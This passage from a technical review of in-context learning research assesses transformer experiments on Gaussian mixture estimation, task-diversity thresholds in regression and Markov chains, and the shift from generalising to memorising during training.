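In a related experiment in an appendix, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of 32, 64 and 128 points and tested each model on samples of the same size it was trained on. Estimates improved with sample size, which they take as support for the claim that training produces "a statistically meaningful algorithm". But three specialised rules, each tuned to its own sample size, would show the same improvement, because larger samples make the problem easier for any sensible estimator. The experiment therefore does not test whether a single model generalises across sample sizes.

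Both experiments also use smaller samples than those at which a failure would be most informative. The estimates from an algorithm such as well-initialized EM keep improving at 1,000 or 100,000 points, and a fourfold increase in sample size offers little chance of detecting a flawed approximation. Other studies have tested much larger increases for other estimation problems.

### Testing on displaced centres

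The other shift changes the positions of the clusters. Chen and colleagues added normal noise, with a scale $\sigma_p$ from 0 to 10, to the cluster centres of 8-dimensional test tasks and compared the transformer with EM and the spectral method. Errors grew greatly. The error axis reaches 125 in the charts comparing the three methods, but ends at 8 for the transformer's in-distribution results, even in 128 dimensions. The transformer still beat EM when there were more than two clusters.

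Chen and colleagues explain the growing errors by saying that "the estimation problem gets much harder" with a larger perturbation. This is doubtful, because the perturbation moves the centres apart while the noise around each centre keeps a variance of 1. That makes it easier to tell which point belongs to which cluster.

The geometry is simple to work out. A coordinate that is uniform between −5 and 5 has variance 100/12, and the perturbation adds $\sigma_p^2$. The expected squared distance between two centres in 8 dimensions, leaving aside the filter, is therefore

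$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 = 2 \cdot 8 \left(\frac{100}{12} + \sigma_p^2\right).$$

Its square root grows from 11.5 without perturbation to 41.6 at the largest scale. The table compares this distance with the errors of two idealised estimators. One is given the cluster memberships and averages 32 points per cluster. The other finds every centre exactly, then clips each coordinate to between −5 and 5, which is roughly what a Bayes estimator for the training cube would do. Distances are root mean squares per pair of centres, and errors are root mean squares per centre.

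| Perturbation scale | Distance between two centres | Centres still inside the training cube | Error with known memberships | Error of exact estimate, clipped to the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 51% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 2% | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 41.6 | 0.03% | 0.5 | 19.4 |

The best achievable error stays at about 0.5 throughout. This agrees with Kwon and Caramanis's theorem that the error of well-initialized EM does not depend on the distances between centres. Wider separation also makes EM less sensitive to its starting point, because the permitted starting error grows in proportion to the smallest distance between centres.

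EM behaves quite differently when it starts badly. One estimated centre may then have to cover two true clusters, in which case it settles halfway between them and misses each by half the distance between them, about 6 without perturbation and about 21 at the largest scale. The spectral method becomes less precise as the centres move away from the origin. The errors of both baselines can therefore grow even as the data become more informative. These errors reflect weaknesses of the two methods, so they are not a lower limit on the error of a good estimator.

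Because the best achievable error stays flat, the transformer's rising error is its own failure to generalise. A rising error would have been compatible with a general procedure if the problem had become harder. The clipped estimator also degrades gradually, and at scale 10 its error is slightly below that of an EM estimate stuck between two clusters. A model confined to the training cube could therefore both degrade gradually and beat EM, the two observations on which Chen and colleagues base their conclusion.

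These results also do not prove that the transformer clips its answers. It might extrapolate part of the way, or assign points to the wrong clusters once the inputs become unfamiliar. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the estimated centres with the true ones, because an average error is not enough.

### What the approximation theorems prove

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with two theorems. One concerns EM and rests on a neat correspondence between EM and attention. When the square in the E-step is expanded, the term $\|x_i\|^2$ cancels, which leaves

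$$w_k(x_i) \propto \exp\!\left(\log \pi_k + x_i \cdot \mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2\right).$$

An attention layer also exponentiates dot products and normalises the results. If the query is built from the data point and the keys from the centres and mixture weights, the attention weights are exactly the membership probabilities. A second attention layer can then average the data points, weighted by those probabilities, which is the M-step. The feed-forward networks in between approximate the logarithms and squares that the construction needs. Each EM step takes two layers, so a 12-layer transformer is deep enough for six steps.

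The theorem shows that weights with this behaviour exist, but not that meta-training finds them. Chen and colleagues list the optimisation dynamics as an open question. Existence proofs for regression also don't show that training finds the weights.

The construction also receives starting values for the centres and mixing weights, while the trained transformer receives only the data and the number of clusters. The proof assumes that every starting centre is close to a true centre, within one sixteenth of the smallest distance between true centres. Finding such a start is the difficult part of the problem, as the result of Jin and colleagues shows, and the trained transformer is not given one.

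The theorem as proved also does not cover the experiments because of the separation it assumes between clusters. It requires the smallest distance between centres to be at least $C\sqrt{\log(\rho K)}$, where $C$ is at least 128 and $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest mixing weight to the smallest. For two equally large clusters, this minimum is about 107. The longest diagonal of the training cube is 28 in 8 dimensions and 57 in 32 dimensions, so no training task in these dimensions meets the condition. In 128 dimensions the diagonal is 113, and only centres in nearly opposite corners would qualify. However, constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, and EM can work at much smaller separations.

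Chen and colleagues remark that their theorem holds uniformly over sample sizes and sampling distributions under mild conditions, and that this agrees with the transformer's robustness. The formal bound is more restrictive. Without constants, logarithms and the dependence on the mixing weights, the error after $L$ further EM steps is at most of the order of

$$\beta^L + \sqrt{\frac{Kd}{n}} + n\,(R + d)\,\varepsilon.$$

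Here $\beta < 1$ is the factor by which each EM step reduces the error, $R$ bounds the size of the centres and the distances between them, and $\varepsilon$ is the precision with which the feed-forward networks approximate their target functions. The last term grows with the sample size. To keep it small, Chen and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ shrink roughly like $n^{-3/2}$, which in their construction requires wider feed-forward networks as $n$ increases. The required width also grows with $R$. For a transformer of fixed size, the guarantee therefore weakens as the sample grows and covers only a bounded range of centres. It gives no reason to expect a fixed, trained model to withstand either shift, though the model still might.

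Their other theorem, on the spectral method, is further from the trained model. It shows that a transformer can carry out power iteration on a cubic tensor, but the input already contains the tensor, which a real estimator has to compute from data. The construction omits the normalisation in each round and uses one more attention head than there are dimensions, so it has nine heads in 8 dimensions, while the trained model has four. Chen and colleagues leave approximating the full spectral method to future work.

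The trained network may not follow the EM construction closely. In one of the paper's experiments, a transformer with only 3 layers still performed reasonably well, and deeper ones were only slightly better, especially with two clusters. In the construction, 3 layers are enough for only one EM step. Either the trained network does more computation in each layer than the construction does, or it finds the centres by another method.

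*Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* (2025) similarly constructs attention weights that carry out Lloyd's algorithm, a relative of EM that assigns each point entirely to its nearest centre. Maulen Soto, Marion and Boyer (2025) study training in *Attention-based clustering*. They show that, in a simplified layer with two attention heads, minimising a suitable loss on unlabelled data aligns the heads' parameters with the true centres of the mixture. These weights store the centres of one mixture, however, while a meta-trained estimator has to infer new centres from every context.

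### Tests that would strengthen the conclusion

The most useful addition would be a baseline that approximates the best achievable error. The experimenter knows the true centres, so the baseline could be EM started from them. A practical version could start EM from the spectral estimate or keep the best of many random starts. If the transformer's error stayed close to this baseline as the perturbation grew, that would be strong evidence against the model depending on the training cube.

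Moving a whole dataset would test this dependence more directly. Adding 10 to every coordinate of every data point moves the maximum-likelihood centres by exactly 10 in every coordinate, because the likelihood depends only on differences between points and centres. A Bayes estimator for the training cube cannot shift its estimates by the same amount, since they all stay inside the cube. The distances between clusters do not change, so a harder problem could not explain a failure. Multiplying the data by a constant, the analogue of the label-scaling test in regression, would work less well here because it would also multiply the noise.

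Comparing estimates on individual datasets could provide further evidence. *Transformers Can Optimally Learn Regression Mixture Models* (Pathak, Sen and colleagues, 2023) did this for a related problem, in which each dataset comes from one of several linear regressions. It compared transformers with the optimal predictor for the process that generated the data. For Gaussian mixtures in low dimensions, numerical integration or sampling could approximate the corresponding Bayes estimator. The transformer might agree with that estimator inside the cube but with neither it nor EM outside, which average errors would not show.

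An experimenter would also have to examine the network's internal computation to support the claim that it runs an EM-like procedure. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) did this for a different kind of mixture in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. They constructed a transformer that carries out a step of mirror descent, an iterative optimisation method, then trained transformers from scratch and found that their predictions and attention patterns closely matched those of the construction. For Gaussian mixtures, the equivalent would be to check whether attention weights in alternate layers track the membership probabilities of successive EM steps.

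In *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster*, Park, Clarkson and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller transformer that can execute Lloyd's algorithm, and they train transformers of this kind on a distribution of clustering tasks. They analyse how well the models generalise within that distribution separately from their general clustering ability, and examine where the learned algorithms succeed and fail.

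## How many training tasks does a general solution need?

Chen and colleagues drew new cluster centres for every training task, so storing them would have helped their transformer little. Storing tasks helps when training reuses the same finite list. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on lists of different lengths to find out when they stop behaving as if the listed tasks were the only possible ones. With up to about 64 regression vectors on the list, their main model matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. Further training made the model less like ridge regression on shorter lists and more like it on longer ones, with the change occurring somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Later work confirms that such a transition exists, but the number of tasks at which it occurs varies greatly with the model, the amount of training and the tasks on the list.

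### The experiment

Before training starts, the experimenters draw $M$ vectors from the standard normal distribution in 8 dimensions. Each training sequence combines one of these vectors, chosen at random, with new inputs and noise, so the model sees the same tasks repeatedly but with different data. The experimenters use $M$ to measure task diversity. Training always uses 128 million sequences in total, so each vector appears in 2 million sequences when $M$ is 64 and in about 3,900 when $M$ is 32,768.

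They test each trained model on new data generated from the listed vectors and on data generated from vectors newly drawn from the same normal distribution. They compare the model's errors with those of two benchmarks, the memorising predictor for the list and ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.25$. They also measure the squared difference between the model's predictions and each benchmark's, averaged over all 16 positions in the sequence and divided by the dimension.

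### Where the transition lies

Up to about $2^6 = 64$ tasks, the model's error on listed tasks was almost the same as the memorising predictor's, and its error on new tasks was far above ridge's. Beyond 64 tasks, the model moved away from the memorising predictor and towards ridge on both tests. The memorising predictor also gets closer to ridge as the list grows, but much more slowly than the transformer did.

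This crossover in performance is smooth, but a sharper boundary appeared when Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training. They raised the number of sequences per update from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, which gives the model more data on every listed task and should make the tasks easier to memorise. The predictions did move away from ridge with lists of $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ vectors, but with $2^{15}$ or more they moved towards ridge, on listed and new tasks alike. Doubling the number of updates, with the batch size fixed, put the boundary in the same place. They call this boundary the task diversity threshold.

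They extrapolate from a fourfold increase in data that, with unlimited data per task, the smooth crossover would become a sudden switch from one algorithm to the other. To test whether the models above the threshold were simply undertrained, they trained a smaller transformer four times as long. Its threshold stayed near $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks.

Two further checks suggest that the models on either side of the threshold differ in kind. The first tested regression vectors on paths between pairs of vectors from the training list, with their length fixed at the average of the pair's lengths. At the midpoint, a model trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising predictor. A model trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge, and one trained on 32,768 tasks matched ridge.

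The other check compared the weights of trained networks. Two networks lie in the same basin of the loss if the training loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Networks trained on long lists of vectors shared a basin with a network that received a new vector in every sequence. A high loss barrier separated that network from those trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ vectors.

### Why generalising costs training loss

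A model that behaves like ridge has a higher training loss than the memorising predictor, and the difference is still considerable at $2^{15}$ tasks. By a rough calculation, after 15 examples the uncertainty in ridge's estimate still adds about 0.3 to its squared prediction error, on top of the noise variance of 0.25. Those 15 examples carry about 22 bits of information about the task vector, and 15 bits are enough to identify one of the 32,768 training vectors. A model that had memorised these vectors could usually identify the right one by the end of the sequence and remove most of the extra 0.3.

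The same list is much less useful for new tasks. The closest of 32,768 random vectors is typically about 0.9 away from a new one, which corresponds to a squared error of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 for ridge regression. The list is therefore far too sparse for memorising it to explain the transformer's success on new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayes estimator for the list. The transformer's predictions still match a Bayes estimator whose prior is the normal distribution from which the list was drawn. Training leads to this broader prior even though the narrower one would give a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the cause is some implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the architecture or the optimiser rather than the loss.

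### Dimension, weight decay and model size

The threshold rises with the dimension of the regression problem. Raventós and colleagues trained a larger transformer on problems of different dimensions $D$, giving it contexts of up to $2D$ examples and scaling the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The table shows these results alongside those for their other two models.

| Transformer | Dimension | Threshold, in training tasks | Tasks per dimension |
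|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | about 2,900 | about 360 |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 | 2,000 to 4,100 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | about 16,000 | about 2,000 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 16 | about 33,000 | about 2,000 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 32 | about 66,000 | about 2,000 |

Doubling the dimension roughly doubled the threshold. With only three dimensions tested and list lengths that doubled at each step, this is weak evidence for an exact law, but it does rule out the exponential growth expected if training had to cover the whole task space. With a list of about a million vectors, the transformer stayed close to ridge in every dimension tested, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge as the dimension rose.

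Raising weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small) across three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, but it also made the predictions worse. A low threshold is therefore not a goal in itself, because a model can stop memorising and still be a mediocre estimator.

By contrast, making the 4-layer model wider or deeper raised its threshold, perhaps because a larger network can store more tasks. Widening the 8-layer model made no difference, and Raventós and colleagues suspect that it was already large enough that extra capacity no longer affected the threshold. Scaling up a model on a fixed set of tasks can therefore make it less general, at least for some model sizes.

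### What counts as a new task here

The new test vectors come from the same normal distribution as the training list, so their lengths and directions follow the same pattern. The experiment shows generalisation from a finite list to the distribution behind it. It does not test vectors ten times as long, or directions systematically excluded from the list. Goddard and colleagues treat how much of the task space training covers as a separate kind of diversity.

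In a variant of the experiment, the vectors were drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Transformers above the threshold then matched the best estimator for the Laplace distribution. Because the estimator changed with the distribution the list was drawn from, the result favours the broad-prior hypothesis over the general-procedure hypothesis.

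### A solvable model

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set out to explain these findings with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It has a single layer of linear attention, which uses the dot products between queries and keys as they are, without turning them into positive weights that sum to one. After some simplification, and leaving out one minor term, its prediction for a new input $x$ is

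$$\hat y = x^\top\, \Gamma \left( \frac{D}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i \right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a $D \times D$ matrix of trained weights. In this model each coordinate of an input has variance $1/D$, so with a long context the expression in brackets comes close to the true vector $w$. If training makes $\Gamma$ the identity matrix, the prediction is then close to $w \cdot x$ for any $w$.

The theory describes what happens as the dimension becomes very large. The other quantities have to grow with it at particular rates, or the result is trivial. Writing $T$ for the number of training sequences, the ratios that stay fixed are

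$$\alpha = \frac{n}{D}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{M}{D}, \qquad \tau = \frac{T}{D^2}.$$

*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) gives the intuition for how each quantity must scale with $D$. The sample size must grow in proportion to $D$ because a regression with $D$ unknowns needs about $D$ examples. The number of tasks must also grow in proportion to $D$ so that the model can learn the statistics of the task distribution. The number of training sequences must grow like $D^2$ because $\Gamma$ has $D^2$ entries to fit.

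Lu and colleagues measure generalisation by a gap $g$, the error on new tasks minus the error on listed tasks. Ridge has a gap of zero because it makes no use of the list. If contexts and training data both become very large, with the ratio $c = \tau/\alpha$ fixed, the gap for linear attention tends to

$$g = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\, c\right) & \text{if } \kappa < 1, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } \kappa > 1. \end{cases}$$

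The transition comes at $\kappa = 1$, or one training task per dimension.

The factor $1-\kappa$ has a geometric explanation. With long contexts, training determines only how $\Gamma$ should act on the listed vectors. A list of $M < D$ vectors spans only $M$ of the $D$ dimensions, so the data don't determine $\Gamma$ in the remaining directions. The slight penalty on large weights in the training objective then sets $\Gamma$ to zero there. On average, a new vector has a fraction $1 - M/D$ of its squared length in those directions, and the model recovers none of it. Once the list spans the whole space, training fully determines $\Gamma$, which then works for every vector.

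With shorter contexts, the kink at $\kappa = 1$ becomes a smooth curve, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$ as the list grows. The memorising predictor's gap falls far more slowly, because the number of training tasks it needs to do well on new ones grows exponentially with $D$. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations in about 100 dimensions closely match the formulas.

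*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the analysis to training tasks that favour some directions over others. The transition stayed at $\kappa = 1$ regardless of the test task distribution. The geometric explanation predicts this, because the test tasks don't affect whether the training vectors span the space.

### Why eight tasks in theory became thousands in practice

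For the 8-dimensional testbed, $\kappa = 1$ means 8 tasks, about 2,000 times fewer than the threshold Raventós and colleagues measured. In both the theory and the experiment, the required number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension, but the constant of proportionality is far larger in the experiment.

Much of the disagreement arises because linear attention, as *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* points out, cannot represent the memorising predictor, whose weights depend exponentially on how well each stored vector fits. Its transition at $\kappa = 1$ therefore marks where the training tasks determine the general rule. A full transformer can represent both rules, and the memorising one still gives a lower training loss long after the general one has become available. The transformer's threshold depends on when memorising stops giving the lower loss, which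 can require many more training tasks.

Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap closed at slightly less than one task per dimension, apparently in line with the theory and far below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. However, these models were trained on only $10D^2$ sequences (4,000 in 20 dimensions), repeated thousands of times. The models of Raventós and colleagues were trained on 128 million different sequences, so they had a far better chance to learn each listed task. A small gap is also weaker evidence than agreement with ridge, because a model that always predicts zero has no gap. The gap therefore needs to be read together with the error.

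Reusing a fixed dataset also affects the theory, which predicts that error peaks when the number of training sequences equals the number of trained weights, about $D^2$. The transformers showed a similar peak. Lu and colleagues do not expect this peak when every update uses new data, as in most of the experiments on transformers.

Other analyses of linear attention also arrive at modest numbers. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a fixed context length, a one-layer model needs only a small number of independent tasks to come close to the best possible error on unseen tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training process exactly for a model of finite size. If there are fewer training sequences than trained weights, the data leave some combinations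 of weights undetermined. Each sequence has its own regression vector, so the number of tasks equals the number of sequences. The result therefore cannot separate the effect of more tasks from that of more data, as the finite list was designed to do.

### Two thresholds in a different problem

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* consistently found that models shift from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks grows, across settings that included regression and predicting draws from an urn.

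Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that the number of training tasks needed for a general solution can involve two separate thresholds. They trained a two-layer transformer on a fixed list of Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has 10 states and its own table of transition probabilities. The transformer can either identify which training chain produced the context and recall its table, or estimate the probabilities from the transitions in the context, which also works for new chains.

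With fewer than about 94 chains, the model switched to memorising without ever learning to estimate transitions. Near that number, whether a run developed the general solution depended on its random starting weights, with few intermediate cases. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between the parts of the network that implement the two solutions. To test this, they slowed the learning of the general solution without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Neither change made the training chains less varied, so the threshold cannot depend on the training tasks alone.

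The other threshold is near 7,000 chains, above which they expect the model never to memorise, however long it trains. They extrapolated this figure from how long models trained on fewer chains took to memorise. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains a model had memorised, gave about 5,000. They attribute the threshold to limited capacity. In a stripped-down version of the network, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognised task into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

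The task diversity threshold in regression resembles the upper of these two numbers, because it is also the point above which more training no longer moves the model towards memorisation. A capacity limit would explain why the threshold rose when Raventós and colleagues enlarged their smallest model, but it fits less well with their 8-layer model, whose threshold did not change with width.

### Which tasks, and not only how many

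All these experiments draw their task lists at random, so changing a list's length also changes its statistics. A short list has a mean some way from zero, spreads more in some directions than in others, and differs from the underlying normal distribution in other ways. These differences shrink as the list grows. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* argues that the number of tasks matters mainly because it controls these differences.

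Its most extreme demonstration uses only four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that they have mean zero and equal spread in every direction. The model was a random-features network, which keeps its internal features fixed and trains only the weights that combine them. With contexts of 96 examples, it predicted almost perfectly on new task vectors and had not begun to memorise the four tasks after a billion training sequences. With random lists of tasks in 8 dimensions, the same type of network behaved like the memorising predictor up to about 4 tasks, then moved closer to ridge as the number of tasks increased to about 64. The transition therefore doesn't require attention or learned features.

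The experiment with transformers is closer to that of Raventós and colleagues. It used 12-layer models, 8 dimensions and noise variance 0.25. Each list had 256 training tasks, well below the usual threshold, with mean zero and equal spread in every direction. The lists differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, a statistic related to kurtosis that is zero for a normal distribution but not for a finite random sample from one. The model trained on an ordinary random sample came close to ridge and then began to memorise. Reducing the fourth cumulant to 0.3 times its original value delayed memorisation, and with a value of zero the model kept generalising until training ended.

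With the number of tasks fixed, the composition of the task list determined whether the transformer memorised within the training run. This is strong evidence against treating $2^{14}$ or $2^{15}$ as a minimum number of tasks for generalisation. Even on the adjusted list, however, a memorising predictor has a lower training loss than a general one, and the model can still fit higher-order irregularities in the list.

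The Laplace result complicates the explanation. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues matched the best estimator for Laplace-distributed vectors, which depends on finer features of the distribution than its mean and spread. A model that relied only on the mean and spread of its training tasks would arrive at ridge regression whatever distribution they came from. Transformers can evidently learn some higher-order statistics of a list of tasks without memorising its entries, but how they separate features of the distribution from chance features of the sample remains unexplained.

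## Why can a model generalise early in training and memorise later?

A transformer trained on 64 regression vectors may be close to ridge regression partway through training but can end up close to the memorising predictor. Whether it has learned a general estimator therefore depends on when someone tests it. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so it can't be used to detect the change.

### The transient pattern in regression

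Panwar and colleagues noticed this effect in linear regression, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on 8-dimensional regression, using lists of 1 to 32,768 task vectors, and tested checkpoints from throughout each run on newly drawn vectors.

With lists of 16 to 128 vectors, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then climbed back to that of the memorising predictor. Models trained on the shortest lists approached the memorising predictor more or less directly. Those trained on 362 or more vectors approached ridge and stayed there until training stopped, while those trained on 182 or 256 vectors ended up in between. The task diversity threshold was far lower than in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, who used a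 deeper network and noisier data, so the list lengths at which generalisation is transient do not carry over between set-ups.

The detour also appears on a task the models trained on. All the lists shared one vector, so Carroll and colleagues could compare every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences from that task. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The second direction roughly separated ridge from the memorising predictor, although the analysis had not used either benchmark. Models trained on longer lists moved further towards ridge before turning back. However, the first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of what changed during training.

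### An earlier case: labelling images

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already described such a reversal in a classification problem in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each context contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the transformer to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the transformer could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could recall it from its weights. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, which made recall useless.

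Accuracy on the relabelled images rose and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall. Stephanie Chan and colleagues reported in 2022 that these settings strongly favour learning from the context, but they stopped training after 500,000 updates, before accuracy peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million updates.

Their result is harder to explain than the regression result. A regression model lowers its training loss by memorising its list, but here copying and recall can both label every training image correctly. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never selects the matching images perfectly, which would leave copying with a slightly higher loss. They left this idea for future work.

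### Training as a choice between two predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns the pattern into a formula. It treats the transformer's output as a weighted mixture of the memorising predictor's output and that of a generalising predictor, which is the Bayes estimator for the distribution behind the task list:

$$\hat y = p\,\hat y_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\,\hat y_{\text{gen}}.$$

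The weight $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor, as if training were Bayesian inference about which of the two to use. After $t$ updates on a list of $M$ tasks, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) \;-\; \log 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr).$$

The first term is the evidence from training. $\Delta L(M)$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the listed tasks. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence would grow in proportion to the data. Neural networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically approaches its floor as a power of training time, like $A/t^{\alpha}$. Summing these gains over $t$ updates gives the factor $t^{1-\alpha}$, and $\gamma$ sets the scale.

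The second term penalises complexity. $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the experimenters compressed the code for each predictor, along with any stored data it needs, and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. The memorising predictor has to store its whole task list, so $K_{\text{mem}}$ grows with $M$, while $K_{\text{gen}}$ stays the same. The formula gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the prior penalises complexity.

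Early in training there is little evidence, and the simpler, generalising predictor dominates. The evidence for the memorising predictor then builds up until it outweighs the fixed penalty. The two have equal weight at

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 0.5, the complexity penalty 10 and $\gamma\,\Delta L$ 0.1. The memorising predictor then has a weight of 0.7% after 2,500 updates, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. If a longer list doubles the penalty and halves the loss advantage, the weight reaches 50% after 160,000 updates instead of 10,000. In an experiment that stops at 100,000 updates, the model with the shorter list would look like a memoriser and the one with the longer list like a generaliser, though both shift from generalising to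 memorising if trained for long enough.

### How well the formula fits

The experiments cover three families of tasks. In the first, a transformer is given balls drawn from one of a list of urns and predicts the next draw. It can do this by identifying the urn or by counting the balls of each type and adding one to each count. The second family is linear regression in 8 to 16 dimensions. The third is a classification problem like the one with handwritten characters, but with noisy random vectors instead of images.

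For each combination of context length, dimension and network width, the experimenters trained transformers on 11 task lists of different lengths. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 80% of the combinations of list length and training time, and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 such sets of runs, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification.

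The fitted weights also have a correlation of 0.98 or more with the transformers' relative distance from the two predictors. This adds little independent confirmation, because if the distance is squared and the output is a mixture, the relative distance equals $p$ algebraically.

The formula's prediction about timing is a harder test. The time until memorisation takes over should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. It did for urns, in runs of up to 10 million updates on a list of 512 tasks, but on the two longest lists the switch to memorisation came later than predicted.

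Wider networks memorised more, which the formula fits with a smaller $\beta$. But the experimenters refitted $\beta$ for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width but did not predict it. In the 16-dimensional classification experiments, they also had to multiply the generalising predictor's program length by five, because the compressed code did not reflect how readily transformers memorise a few items. With a constant learning rate, some models levelled off before they had fully memorised their tasks. Lowering the rate over time helped in some runs, but not reliably. In regression, it worked with 500 warm-up updates and failed with 5,000.

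Carroll and colleagues offer a similar explanation but measure complexity inside the trained network. They use the local learning coefficient, which reflects how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly and works as a count of effective parameters. For models that ended up memorising, the coefficient rose with the length of the list and overtook the value for ridge at about the length where the transient pattern begins. This supports a trade-off between loss and complexity without relying on compressed Python code. However, the measured complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the explanation does not predict. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks had not fully learned the memorising predictor.

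### Competition between algorithms

The experiments behind the formula fit it only to predictions on training tasks, which is an important gap here. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had already connected behaviour on training tasks with errors on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, a kind of task that Gibson and colleagues also used later.

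Park and colleagues compared the transformers with four algorithms. Two recall a training chain and two estimate from the context. In each pair, one algorithm uses only how often states occur and the other uses the transitions between them. At each checkpoint, they found the mixture of the four that best reproduced the transformer's predictions on training chains, then used that mixture to predict the transformer's error on new chains.

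With 64 training chains, the transformer first relied on state frequencies and then switched abruptly to estimating transitions, which also works for new chains. After about 1,000 updates, it began to drift towards recalling the training chains. The mixtures correctly predicted both the sudden improvement on new chains and the slow decline afterwards, even though Park and colleagues had fitted them without data from new chains. This is good evidence that the model loses generality because its algorithm is already changing on familiar tasks.

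The method needs new weights for every checkpoint, so it can show which algorithm dominates at each one but not why or when another will replace it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that the method needs more than 900 fitted numbers for many of the paper's sets of runs, while the paper's formula needs three.

Park and colleagues also found that the number of tasks alone is a poor measure of diversity. When they reduced the chains from ten states to two, the transformer almost never adopted the general algorithm, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, so a list of two-state chains is much easier to store.

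### Different learning speeds

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) give an explanation that does not directly involve complexity. They used a one-layer transformer and a list of $M$ random vectors, each with one of two labels. The context always includes a labelled copy of the vector the model must label, so the attention layer can learn to copy the answer. The feed-forward network can also learn to recall each vector's label from memory.

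In a simplified version of this model, the attention layer and the feed-forward network each add a score to the output, and they interact only through the remaining error. While copying is still weak, it develops at a rate proportional to $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the context and $c$ is the average probability that the feed-forward network gives to the wrong label. This probability starts near one half and falls as the network memorises. If it falls fast enough, too little error remains to train the attention layer, and copying never develops.

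The outcome therefore depends on a race. The time that copying needs grows in proportion to $n$ and does not depend on $M$. In separate experiments with feed-forward networks, Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed for memorisation grows roughly as $M^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold

$$M^* \propto n^{1/0.7} \approx n^{1.43}.$$

Doubling the context length should therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. In the full one-layer transformer, the threshold followed a power law in context length with an exponent of 1.41, which agrees with this prediction. The agreement is impressive because the 0.7 used in the prediction came from networks with no attention layer.

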